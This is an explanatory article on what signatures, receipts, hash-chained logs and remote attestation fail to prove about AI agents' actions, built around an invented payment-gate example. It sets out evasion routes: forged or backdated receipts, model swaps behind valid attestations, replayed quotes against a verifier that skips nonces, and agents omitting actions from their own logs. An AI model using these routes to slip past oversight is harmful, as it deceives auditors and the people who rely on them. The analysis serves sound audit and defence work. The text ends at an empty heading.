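# Stating what the evidence from AI oversight tools does not establish

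## What is a non-claim, and why do oversight tools need them?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by itself, such as sending email, editing files or buying things. Companies that run agents use *oversight mechanisms*, which are tools that watch, record, check or block what an AI system does. A *relying party* is anyone who bases a decision on the evidence these tools produce, such as a buyer who signs a contract or a regulator who decides not to step in.

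A *claim* is a statement that the developer offers evidence for and agrees to answer for. A *non-claim* is an explicit statement that the evidence does not establish a particular thing. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for tracing what happens to a request on its way through language-model services, lists its non-claims in a section headed "What AEX does not prove", including the exact identity of the model that answered and the absence of hidden behaviour.

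Developers need to write down non-claims because the words used to describe the evidence suggest more than it establishes. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how readers of decision records take "accepted" to mean "true", and "released" to mean that anyone may use the item for anything. "Verified" and "attested" are easy to misread in the same way. Brandes points to earlier work that already used non-claims, putting the limits in the record itself.

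### What monitors and gates produce

A *monitor* looks for a given kind of behaviour and raises an alert when it detects it. Its developers test it on cases where they know the right answer and publish a score. One common score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the monitor misses a case or raises a false alarm.

A *gate* is an oversight mechanism that an action must pass before it takes effect. Under the draft specification *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a gate can allow an action, deny it, limit its rate, or hold it until a person approves it.

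Both kinds of tool can keep logs, or running lists of events. A gate may also issue a *receipt*, a signed record of one action or decision. Receipts vary a good deal in content. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires receipts to include the operation and its parameters, the person the agent acts for, the policy that matched, the decision, any approver's identity and the outcome. Farley's receipts omit the details of the request to protect privacy, and the type for purchases has fields for the amount and currency but not the payee. Two products can therefore both offer "signed receipts" even if only one can show who was supposed to receive the money.

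Most of this evidence relies on some basic cryptography. A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or message. Changing one character produces a very different hash, so two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing hashes. A program can hash a forged invoice just as it can a real one, so matching hashes don't show that the file's contents are true.

A *key* is a long number that a program uses to sign or encrypt data. For signing, keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and can share the public key with anyone.

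The signer uses the private key to compute a *digital signature* from the data, and anyone can check it with the public key. If the check succeeds, somebody who had the private key signed exactly this data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for US federal agencies in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023).

In a *hash chain*, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, unless they also rewrite every later entry.

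A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), it gives some assurance that outsiders cannot read or change the data in use there, or change the code. These outsiders can include the machine's owner.

Such an environment can produce a *remote attestation*, a signed report of what software a machine is running, which someone without access to the machine can check. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, carefully describes the result as showing that the hardware and software configuration matches expected values. If the expected software has a fault, a match confirms that the faulty software is running.

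Hashes, signatures and chains are used to check *integrity*, which means that nobody has altered the records supplied. Integrity is separate from *completeness*, which means that no relevant event is missing from the records.

### A payment gate

In an invented example, a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice and proposes a payment, with a payee, an account number and an amount. A gate between the agent and the bank checks every proposed payment, blocks those that nobody in the finance team has approved, and signs a receipt for each decision. The receipts form a hash chain, and the gate's software runs in a trusted execution environment. Before release, the vendor's testers tried forty ways of getting an unapproved payment through, and the gate stopped them all. The vendor advertises the gate as providing "verified safe payments".

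Suppose a fraudster emails the company a fake invoice for $4,800. The agent proposes the payment, and a clerk with sixty approvals to get through clicks yes. The gate releases the payment to the fraudster and signs a receipt. Nothing has malfunctioned. The signature is valid, the chain is unbroken and the attestation matches.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a constructed case of the same kind. A firm states that "a person approves every external email", and Zhao rewrites the statement so an auditor could check it. The new version names a policy and its version number, covers a single month, lists three records and who writes each, and sets in advance what would count as support or contradiction. It also covers less than the original, because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. The worksheet has an "out of reach"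 field for what the records cannot prove, however good they are: what the approver understood or intended, and who bears legal responsibility. By Zhao's standard, "our agent is safe" and "verified safe payments" both fail without any check of the logs, because they name no policy, period or records.

Suppose the vendor replaces the slogan with a claim specific enough to be wrong: *no payment from the agent reaches the bank unless someone in the finance team has approved it*. The vendor could then add four kinds of small print, which people often confuse.

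| What the vendor writes | What it is | If the worry comes true |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not show that the invoice is genuine." | Non-claim | The claim stands. It never covered invoices, and it can be true while the company pays a forger. |
| "The signing key is not stolen." | Assumption | The receipts no longer support the claim, since a thief could have signed them. The claim may still be true. |
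| "Our tests may have missed a route around the gate." | Residual doubt | The claim is false as soon as an unapproved payment takes that route. |
| "The gate does not try to detect fraud." | Design non-goal | It depends on what the vendor has claimed. |

Whether a statement is a non-claim depends on the claim it accompanies. The vendor's old slogan implies that the invoice is genuine, because a payment to a forger is not safe. Adding "we do not show that the invoice is genuine" would therefore contradict the slogan. The same sentence is an honest non-claim when it accompanies the narrower claim.

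A vendor cannot use a non-claim to get rid of a residual doubt. If its claim covers all payments, it cannot add "We do not claim that there is no way around the gate," because the claim already implies that there is none. The vendor must either limit the claim to payments that pass through the gate or keep the claim and admit the doubt.

An *assumption* is a condition that the vendor takes as given and that must hold for the claim to follow from its evidence. Official documents sometimes mix assumptions with non-claims. In one numbered item, NIST says that the security of digital signatures depends on signers keeping their private keys secret, which is an assumption. In the same item, NIST adds that using a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the overall system, which is a non-claim. A company can act on the assumption by guarding its keys, but it needs other evidence for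 the security of the rest of the system.

A *residual doubt* is a known doubt about a claim that someone has examined, failed to remove, and knowingly accepted. This definition follows *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which distinguishes such doubts from ones that nobody has thought of and ones that people know about but have not dealt with. The vendor's statement about missed routes is therefore a residual doubt only if the vendor looked for such routes. Saying "No system is perfect" would not show that it had, but forty attempts, with a list of what they covered and a reason for stopping there, would be a start.

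*Design non-goals* are the hardest of the four to classify, because they describe the tool and not the evidence. Some still indicate what the evidence does not show. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) presents a prototype whose stated purpose is to show that its protocol can work end to end, and not "to make any hardware-rooted security claim". The Confidential Computing Consortium treats attackers who take chips apart in a laboratory as out of scope, so an attestation is not evidence of protection against them. Other design non-goals do not indicate any limit on the evidence. Bartock and colleagues note that their prototype is only one possible solution and that other products may work just as well, which is a fair remark about scope but does not describe the limits of attestation.

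A list of non-goals, however careful, also omits anything the tool is meant to do but cannot prove. The payment gate is meant to ensure that a person approves each payment. Its receipts show that an approval came from a person's account, but someone with the clerk's password could have given that approval. A non-claim has to state this limit, because a list of non-goals would not mention it when getting a real person's approval is the whole aim of the product.

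### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in safety-critical industries have a standard way to justify claims about a system, called an *assurance case*. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a stated property. An assurance case for safety is called a *safety case*. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that US regulators of medical devices and of road vehicles, among others, promote the practice.

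In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers want to show that a system is reliable by running random tests on it. For this they need a sound oracle, which is a way of judging whether each test came out right.

- Claim: the oracle is sound.
- Evidence: engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system.
- Argument: that result is good enough to justify the claim about the current version.

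If the requirements have changed since the previous version, the evidence does not show how the oracle handles the changed ones, even though it looks strong and may well be accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, unless more is known, the evidence is worth nothing here, because engineers could have obtained it just as easily if the oracle were unsound. This problem is a *defeater*, a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. Here, the doubt is about the step. The payment gate's forty tests would have the same weakness if the vendor had released a new version since they were run.

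An assurance case has a place for some of the vendor's caveats. Bloomfield and Rushby write assumptions into the argument as "side claims", ideally backed by their own evidence, and want the case to record doubts and how the engineers dealt with them. Non-claims fit less easily. NIST's glossary definition of *assurance case* lists claims, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but has no item for what lies outside the top claim. A reader who wants to know about forged invoices has to notice that the case never mentions them.

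### How a valid check becomes a verdict

People who design records for AI agents repeatedly warn against reading too much into them. Schrock (2026), in *EP Authorization Receipts*, writes, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, points out that a hash does not establish that the content is true and that a signature does not establish authorization. On Brömme's account, a recorded approval can show that somebody recorded a decision under a given policy, but it does not by itself show that the decision was wise or that the approver understood the consequences.

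Some of the gaps are more basic. An "allow" receipt in Farley's format shows that the gate gave permission, not that the action happened, so the company's receipt for $4,800 would not prove that the money moved. Farley calls confusing permission with action a common error, but doesn't count cases. *CATP* (2026), another receipt design, acknowledges that its receipts cannot independently prove that the computer issuing them was honest. Who signs the receipts therefore matters, and *Notarized Agents* (2026) finds that several current schemes leave the signing key with the side that runs the agent.

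A payment is safe only if five separate things are true: the gate issued the receipt, the clerk approved the payment and not someone with the clerk's password, the clerk looked at the invoice, the invoice was genuine, and the bank sent the money to the right account. A valid signature shows that someone with the gate's key signed the receipt. If nobody has stolen the key, this establishes the first fact, but not the other four. The vendor's word "verified" accurately describes the signature check, while "safe" requires all five facts. A buyer who sees the two words side by side cannot tell that the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

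## What does a valid signature or attestation leave unproved about keys, hardware and truth?

Suppose the payment gate's vendor offers a buyer three kinds of proof: a signature on every receipt, an attestation from the gate's machine, and a record, signed by the company that hosts the agent's language model, linking each answer to the question the agent asked. Even if all three are valid, the buyer still does not know who controls the signing key, which machine and model did the work, or whether the model's answers were true.

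### Who holds the key

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft specification, describes how to check a receipt for one decision about a request to a language model. The verifier gets the issuer's public key from a source it already trusts, such as a list the buyer keeps. The verifier then compares that key with the one in the receipt, rebuilds the exact bytes the issuer signed, and checks the signature against them. If both checks pass, someone with the private key signed those bytes, and nobody has changed them since.

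Verifiers can easily skip the comparison because the receipt already contains a public key. But a fraudster could create a new key pair, write a receipt for an approved $4,800 payment, sign it with the new private key and include the matching public key. A program that relies on the key inside the receipt would report a valid signature. Chueayen therefore treats such a check as evidence of integrity only, and requires verifiers to get the issuer's key separately. In *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*, a NIST guideline, Barker also treats the owner's identity and the owner's possession of the private key as separate facts that a verifier has to establish.

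A valid authentication tag does not prove who made it when more than one party has the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorizes agents' requests using a secret key that it shares with the user. Shared-key tags are quicker to compute than public-key signatures, but either side can produce them. A company that trusts its own gateway can therefore conclude that a message came from the user, but an outside auditor can't, because the gateway could have made the tag. For cases where outsiders may have to settle a dispute, *aiAuthZ* recommends giving each user a private key, although this slows messages and adds more keys to manage.

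A valid signature does not prove that the signer is honest, even when the key has one known, careful owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign a record of what its own agents do, but notes that the signature "does not prove the action happened" and only commits the company to the record's accuracy. The signature is still useful to a buyer, because a company that signs a false record will find it hard to disown that record later.

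### Stolen keys and old receipts

A stolen key can cast doubt on receipts much older than the theft. Suppose a thief copies the gate's private key on 3 March. The thief can then write a receipt dated 15 January, and it will pass the signature check because whoever signs a receipt also chooses its date. Chueayen acknowledges that the format gives an auditor no way to tell such a forgery from a genuine January receipt. In a guideline on signature timing, NIST (2009) warns that a stated signing time gives no assurance unless the reader can trust its accuracy. NIST (2025) has proposed withdrawing the guideline because other standards bodies now cover time-stamping more fully, so the warning still applies.

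The vendor can *revoke* the key, which means announcing that nobody should trust it from a given date. Revocation alone does not expose the forgery, because the thief can put an earlier date on it, so the auditor needs a date that the thief could not choose.

*RFC 3161* (2001), from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, describes an outside authority that issues time-stamps certifying that a piece of data existed before a particular time. Pinkas et al. explain in *RFC 3628* how to use such a time-stamp with a certificate, which is a signed statement of whose key it is. If the time-stamp predates both the certificate's expiry and any revocation, somebody made the signature while the certificate was valid.

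*Notarized Agents* uses a similar rule in its protocol, Sello. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt and sends it to a public log, which assigns its own time to the entry. Readers reject a receipt signed with a revoked key if the log's time is at or after the revocation, whatever date the receipt itself carries. With the dates above, the rule gives these results:

| Receipt | Date written in it | Date in the log | Result |
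|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 15 January | 15 January | Accepted |
| Forged | 15 January | 12 June | Rejected |
| Forged | 20 April | 20 April | Accepted |

The April forgery gets through because the thief logged it before anyone knew about the theft. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that its rule leaves this window open. If the vendor established the date of the theft, it could backdate the revocation to 3 March, but readers would then also reject fourteen weeks of genuine receipts. Readers may also use a saved copy of the key list for up to 24 hours, so some could go on accepting the stolen key for up to a day after the vendor revokes it.

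Time-stamps protect receipts signed before the key was stolen, provided that the time-stamping authority or log is honest. To tell genuine receipts from forged ones after the theft, the vendor needs evidence about the key, such as a record of each use kept by the device that stores it.

### Why two keys may not mean two parties

A second signature does not prove that a second, independent party was involved, because anyone can create as many keys as they like. The vendor could have the gate sign each receipt and a "verification service" on its own servers sign it again. Both signatures would be valid, but one administrator could have produced them.

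*Notarized Agents* describes Pipelock, a product that keeps the signing key in a separate program, outside the agent's process. This helps if the agent alone has malfunctioned or come under an attacker's control, but not if the operator is dishonest, because the operator also runs the separate program. As of May 2026, signing by an independent third party was planned for Pipelock but had not been released.

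In Sello, the service that receives the agent's request, such as the bank for a payment, does the signing. This is much better evidence than a second signature from the vendor, because the bank is a separate company and sees the request directly. But its independence is still an assumption. *Notarized Agents* assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and concedes that the protocol cannot detect a false account if all of them collude with the operator. A dishonest service can also sign a new receipt for an old event, so that the event seems to have happened again. Calling more services makes collusion harder, but *Notarized Agents* does not present this as a cryptographic guarantee. It also reports that no services use Sello.

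To show that two signers are independent, the vendor would need to say who owns each company, who can use each key and who administers the servers. Contracts, company registers and access records can help with this, but more signatures cannot.

### What remote attestation measures

A receipt may name the model that handled a request, but it doesn't prove that the name is correct. In Chueayen's format, the issuer's software fills in the "model" field, which contains "gpt-4o" in the sample receipt. An operator could switch to a cheaper model, leave the field unchanged and keep issuing valid receipts. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* explains that better signatures would not help because the software that writes the record also supplies every fact in it, including those about itself.

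Responses sometimes name the wrong model. *AEX* cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to be compatible with well-known companies' models. The auditors found 17 of them, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Answers from 45.83% of the connections they evaluated failed a fingerprinting test, which tries to identify a model from what it writes. A name in a response is therefore weak evidence of which model wrote it, though the audit does not show how often official services misname their models.

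Remote attestation gets its evidence from a layer below the software in question. One common source is a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and a set of registers. As the computer starts, it hashes each component and passes the hash to the chip. Software cannot simply write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, and the chip then calculates:

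new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function, the measurement is the component's hash, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Each value depends on the one before, as in a hash chain, so the final value reflects every component and the order in which the computer loaded them.

A verifier then sends the machine a *nonce*, a random number used only once. The chip signs a hash of the registers together with the nonce to produce a *quote*. In trusted execution environments, the processor does the measuring and signing to produce a report in a similar way.

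Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes such an environment for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. Bicakci lists three things for the relying party to check:

- The signature traces back to the chip maker.
- The measurement matches an approved value.
- The nonce is fresh.

If all three hold, the relying party has evidence that a genuine environment started with the approved software.

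A valid quote can show that the promised model is running on the machine only if the operator chose to measure the model. The quote can match for the firmware and operating system while the operator loads a different model afterwards. *Hardware-rooted attestation* notes that measuring the model takes engineering work that not all operators do. Its prototype used an emulated chip and a stand-in hash, and did not measure an actual model file. In the payment example, the attestation shows even less about the model because it covers the gate. If the agent's model runs in another company's data centre, the gate's attestation does not cover it at all.

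To support a claim about the model, the host would have to measure the model file, give the verifier the expected value in advance, and tie each answer to the attested machine, for example by including the answer's hash in the data that the chip signs. Outsiders usually still couldn't confirm the answer by rerunning the model, because many systems choose words partly at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation* notes that they would need the sampling settings, the state of the random number generator and the same numerical software.

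### A verifier that did not check the nonce

In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) found that Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier for remote attestation, had left out one of the three checks. Sokolov ran the verifier on a single workstation and sent it quotes from an emulated TPM, a program that imitates the chip, so Sokolov disclaims any hardware-rooted security result.

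The quotes covered a record of something an AI agent had done. Sokolov hashed the recorded outcome into one of the registers, so that changing the outcome would change the quote. Before any repair, Veraison treated the quotes as follows:

| Quote | Veraison's verdict |
|---|---|
| Genuine and current | Accepted |
| A different outcome in the register | Rejected |
| One byte altered | Rejected |
| Genuine but old, replayed in a new session | Accepted |

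Veraison created a new nonce for every session, and the emulated chip signed it into the quote. But the Veraison component that evaluated these quotes never compared the quote's nonce with the session's. Veraison then copied the session's nonce into its signed report, where a reader could easily mistake it for proof that freshness had been checked. Anyone who captured one good quote could keep presenting it after the machine had changed, as long as the key and the approved values stayed the same.

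Although the test used an emulated chip, the mistake is in how the verifier checks a quote, so it would also affect quotes from a real chip. But of the five Veraison schemes whose code Sokolov read, each for a different kind of hardware or evidence, only the two TPM schemes omitted the comparison. Sokolov ran only one of those two. Both are reference code, and Sokolov does not report anyone exploiting the gap.

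To fix this, Sokolov changed one line to expose the nonce from the quote and added a rule comparing it with the session's nonce. Veraison then accepted a quote in its original session and rejected the identical bytes when Sokolov replayed them in another. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a Veraison contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds replay tests but does not include Sokolov's comparison rule.

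Veraison's rejection of the different outcome also does not prove that the original outcome was true. Veraison could reject it because Sokolov had already registered the hash of the original outcome as part of the approved value. If Sokolov had registered a false outcome, a matching quote would have passed.

A buyer who hears that "the attestation matches" could ask the vendor to replay yesterday's quote and show that the verifier rejects it.

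### Who the buyer has to trust instead

Attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it" (*Hardware-rooted attestation*). A buyer no longer has to take the operator's word for what software started, but does have to trust the chip maker, the verifier and the people who supplied the software.

The chip maker vouches for the keys inside its chips and has to keep fixing the surrounding software. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, when components that attestation relies on need a security update, Intel adds newly signed versions and everyone involved has to deploy them. A buyer therefore needs to know both whether the machine's report has a valid signature and whether the machine has the current fixes.

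SecurityWeek reported that attacks requiring physical access to the machine have defeated some attestation schemes. Chip makers exclude such attacks from their threat models, as AMD does in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). A company that rents computers in someone else's data centre should therefore ask who has physical access to them.

The verifier is also software, and it can have bugs. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, explain that verifiers such as Veraison use a separate plug-in for each hardware platform, and that a bug in one plug-in can compromise verification for every platform. Their system runs each plug-in in a sandbox, which limits the damage a faulty one can do, and identifies the plug-in's code in the signed result. They still assume that the plug-in checks the right things. The sandbox would not catch a plug-in that failed to compare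 nonces.

Somebody also has to decide which measurements to approve. In Bicakci's design, the grant agency signs a list of hashes of the approved model, prompt and scoring rules, and puts it in a public log so that it cannot secretly change the list later. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency both runs the system and keeps the list, and would prefer an outside body to keep it. But if a supplier was compromised and the software contained a backdoor before it was hashed, the machine will match even an independently kept list and still run the backdoor.

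These dependencies are assumptions and should be stated next to the claim. The wording in Bicakci's paper is contradictory on this point, since it calls the integrity of the evaluation "unconditionally guaranteed under the assumption" that the signing key never left the trusted environment.

### Why an attested answer can be false

*AEX* covers messages between a customer's software and a hosted model. The software sends a request and asks for an attestation. The signer, usually the model's host or a gateway in front of it, hashes the request and the answer and signs the two hashes together. The software recomputes both hashes from its own copies and checks the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, a signer the customer trusts has attested that this answer belongs to this request.

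Customers can set *AEX* to cover only certain fields of the request, because a gateway may have good reasons to add others, such as tracking numbers. A reader of the result should therefore check which fields it covers. Some companies also rewrite prompts or remove sensitive passages from answers before passing them on. They can sign receipts for these changes so that the customer can trace the answer it received back to the original. *AEX* does not establish that the changes were reasonable.

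*AEX* states that its scheme does not prove that a model is truthful or factually correct, and lists this first among its non-goals, before hidden prompts and model identity. A dishonest signer also remains a problem, because the signature shows only that this signer vouched for the pair.

In the payment example, suppose the agent queries the model about whether the new account number on an invoice belongs to a long-standing supplier. The fraudster has copied the supplier's letterhead, and the model returns "yes". The request and answer are intact and the signer is honest, so the *AEX* check passes and the company pays the fraudster.

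Proving the model's identity would not have prevented this. *AEX* suggests combining its signatures with remote attestation, so that customers learn which software ran as well as which answer it gave. If the attestation included a measurement of the model, the company could establish that the exact model it paid for had produced the answer, but the account would still belong to the fraudster.

Bicakci makes the same distinction for grant applications. The proposed system would issue a signed, time-stamped bundle for each one, with hashes of the application, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the model's output. An applicant's auditor could use it to confirm that the agency used the approved model and rules and did not alter the scores afterwards. A human panel would make the final decision.

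An applicant might take such a bundle as proof of fair treatment. Bicakci lists several reasons why it is not:

- The model may be inaccurate. "A poorly trained model, consistently applied, will produce attestable but poor evaluations."
- The scoring rules may be flawed or favour certain styles of proposal.
- The model may have learned biases from its training data.
- The chip maker's keys may be compromised, or its firmware may have undisclosed faults.
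- The application may contain hidden instructions that the agency's software fails to remove.

Bicakci cites a study by Sandström and Thelwall that compared language models' scores for grant proposals with expert judgments. The scores partly agreed with the experts' judgments, but they also varied systematically with a proposal's length, its framing and signs of the applicant's institution. An attested system could show the same bias on every proposal and still pass every check.

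The software that removes hidden instructions runs outside the trusted environment and turns the applicant's file into a cleaned version for the model to read. The bundle has a hash of each file, so an auditor can tell which two files were involved, but the hashes do not show that the cleaned version kept everything important. Bicakci's summary that attestation certifies that the model processed "the unmodified input" is therefore slightly too broad, because it is true only of the cleaned file. To check what happened to the original, an auditor has to rerun the cleaning and compare the results.

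Chueayen describes the correctness of a decision as "outside any evidence format". That is right about receipts, but other evidence can sometimes settle the matter easily. For example, a clerk can phone the supplier on a number the company already has. A grant score can't be checked against a known answer. The agency would have to compare many of the model's scores with experts' scores, test whether irrelevant features such as length change the result, and let applicants appeal. This would give it an error rate for the system, which would help it decide how much weight to give the scores, but would not show that any one applicant's score was right.

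The table pairs each mechanism with the evidence that a buyer would still need.

| Mechanism | Claim it supports | Tempting inference | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checked against a trusted public key | Someone with the private key signed this exact record. | The named company signed it, and the record is true. | Who controls the key, and outside confirmation of the event |
| Tag made with a shared key | Someone with the shared key made the tag. | The user sent the message. | A signature from a key that only the user has |
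| Outside time-stamp | The record existed before the stated time. | The key's rightful owner signed it. | The date of any theft, and a record of each use of the key |
| Two signatures | Holders of two keys signed. | Two independent parties confirm the event. | Who owns each company and who can use each key |
| Remote attestation | The measured software matched approved values, and the report is current if the verifier compared the nonce. | The promised model is running on a secure machine. | A measurement of the model, a replay test of the verifier, current security fixes and control of physical access |
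| *AEX* signature on a model's answer | The signer vouched that this answer belongs to this request. | The named model gave the answer, and the answer is true. | Attestation of the model, and an independent check of the answer |
| Attested grant evaluation | The approved model applied the approved rules to the cleaned application. | The score is fair and correct. | Bias tests, comparison with experts, and a review of the rules and the cleaning |

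## Why can an intact log not show that nothing is missing?

A buyer can use a signature, a time-stamp or an attestation to check a record that the vendor has supplied, but has nothing to check if a payment left no record.

A hash chain can show that someone removed a receipt from the middle, because the removal breaks the link to the next one. But if the agent pays someone by a route that avoids the gate, the gate never writes a receipt, so there is no link to break. And if the newest receipts disappear, the chain ends earlier but every remaining link still matches. A program that checks the chain will then report no error unless someone outside has kept a note of its last entry.

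Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, caused this kind of loss on purpose. The gate writes each decision to a hash chain in a database before it answers the agent, and gives no decision if it cannot write. Over 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk, the gate received 155,946 requests. Shaw kept a separate list of the gate's answers, and every decision on that list was in the chain.

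Shaw then changed one setting so that the database reported an entry as saved slightly before it had reached the disk. In five more runs, each with a database crash, the chain lost a total of seven decisions that the gate had already sent out, at least one per run. All five chains still verified, and the losses could be detected only from the separate list.

The experiment ran on one laptop, with accidental faults, an honest operator, and the assumption that every action went through the gate. The opposite error also occurred. In the 70 runs, the chain recorded decisions on 287 requests whose sender never got an answer, so even a complete list of decisions does not show what the agent did.

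*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a hash-chained logging system, calls completeness "an explicit non-goal" because the system protects only the events that reach the recorder. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the integrity of logs on four levels (no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed), but even a signed log can omit events such as payments.

### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao asks what an auditor would need in order to confirm a claim about everything an agent did. The claim must name four things: its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes each of them. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records, and must fix the rule for reaching a verdict before looking at them. For the payment gate, the four could be:

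- Policy: someone in the finance team approves the payee, account number and amount before each payment.
- Scope: every payment the agent made in March.
- Records: the gate's receipts, the finance system's list of approvals and the bank statement.
- Writers: the gate, the finance system and the bank.

The rule then returns one of three verdicts. The claim is *supported* if the records establish that it is true, *contradicted* if they establish that it is false, and *undecidable* if they fit both possibilities.

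*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026), on diagnosing faults in groups of agents, uses a similar three-way verdict and requires that deleting records never reverse a verdict, though it may make the verdict unknown. A rule that treated a lost list of approvals as proof that nobody had approved anything would break this requirement.

### Two histories, one log

Zhao proves what a rule can and cannot decide under these assumptions:

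- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

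A rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

Suppose an agent's log for March lists two payments, both approved. In one history, the agent made only those two. In another, it also made a third payment that nobody approved and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict on the claim that nothing is missing. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with the third payment, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Zhao's central lemma states the general result that no sound rule can decide a claim if the same records fit one history in which the claim holds and another in which it fails.

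The lemma implies that no sound rule can ever return "supported" for a claim about coverage if the agent could always have made one more unapproved payment without changing any independent record. More detail in the agent's own log would not help. Auditors of company accounts face the same problem, so they start from outside documents, such as third-party confirmations, and trace them into the books.

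The same applies to approvals. If only the audited party records them, the records would look the same even if no person had approved anything. Supporting the claim that a person gave the approvals therefore requires an independent record of each one, including every detail that the policy says a person must approve. If that record leaves out the account number, the clerk may have approved a payment to a different account.

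Stronger integrity checks do not reveal missing entries. Leaving a payment out of the log does not change the entries that the agent signed, so the signatures and the hash chain still verify. An independent time-stamp on those entries still matches because it covers only what the audited party submitted.

The claim that every payment was approved is much easier to refute than to support, because one exception refutes it, while support has to rule out every possible exception. If the records show a payment by the agent, and a complete list of approvals contains none that covers it, the claim is false whatever else the records leave out. A vendor who keeps few records is therefore unlikely to be contradicted, so "no auditor has ever found an unapproved payment" is weak evidence if the auditors saw only the vendor's log.

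The lemma holds whether or not the audited party is honest. If the agent can also invent entries, the same log fits even more histories, so supporting a claim is no easier. Refutation is more vulnerable to faulty records. An auditor could call a true claim false if the list of approvals had lost an hour of entries, or if the agent had logged a payment it never made. An auditor could also wrongly support a claim if a thief used the clerk's password and the finance system recorded the approval as the clerk's.

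A log can support the claim that no payment is missing if the agent can reach the bank only through a gateway that someone else runs, because the gateway's log would then show every payment. But the log cannot show that there is no other route, so somebody has to establish that separately. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for recording groups of agents in which components outside the agents number the events on each channel, such as tool calls or messages, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This solves only part of the problem, because events on an unmonitored channel are not numbered, and readers still have to assume that no such channel exists.

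### Five states of evidence for one claim

Zhao applies the method to the rewritten claim, which covers external emails that an agent sent with attachments in March. The policy requires a *grant* for each email. A grant is an approval that the user gives beforehand through a separate authorization server, and it names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway each keep a log. Zhao invented all the records for teaching, so the case illustrates the reasoning but does not show how often real agents break such rules.

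| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which require approval | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not record any emails. |
| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server has the user's approval. | This email meets the policy. |
| C | The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant for it. | This email violates the policy, so the March claim is contradicted. |
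| D | The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration lost the server's log for that hour. | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The email in state B does not support the March claim on its own. To support it, an auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

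The surviving records contain no grant in either C or D. In C, the server's log is complete, so the absence of a grant is evidence that nobody gave one. In D, the lost records may have included one. Zhao would report the loss as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the email.

State E may not be a contradiction, though it also looks like one because the server has no grant for the fourth email. A person may have sent that email from the agent's account, and the claim covers only emails that the agent sent. Alternatively, the agent may have sent it by a route that its log does not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent this one.

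### Why a confirmation click is not an authorization

In state C, the agent's own interface wrote the record of a "yes" click. The record shows that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The user may well have clicked "yes" and wanted the email sent, but a faulty interface could have logged the same confirmation without a click. Zhao cites AIMS, a draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server.

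For payments, the clerk would issue a grant by approving the payee, account number and amount in a finance system that the agent cannot write to, and the gate would compare each payment with that approval. If the clerk approved payments on the agent's own screen instead, a faulty agent could show the clerk one account number and send the bank another.

Zhao answers the objection that people should confirm every action individually by arguing that this may encourage them to click without thinking, whereas a grant for a clearly defined batch can still be checked.

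### What readers could tell from a record with one writer

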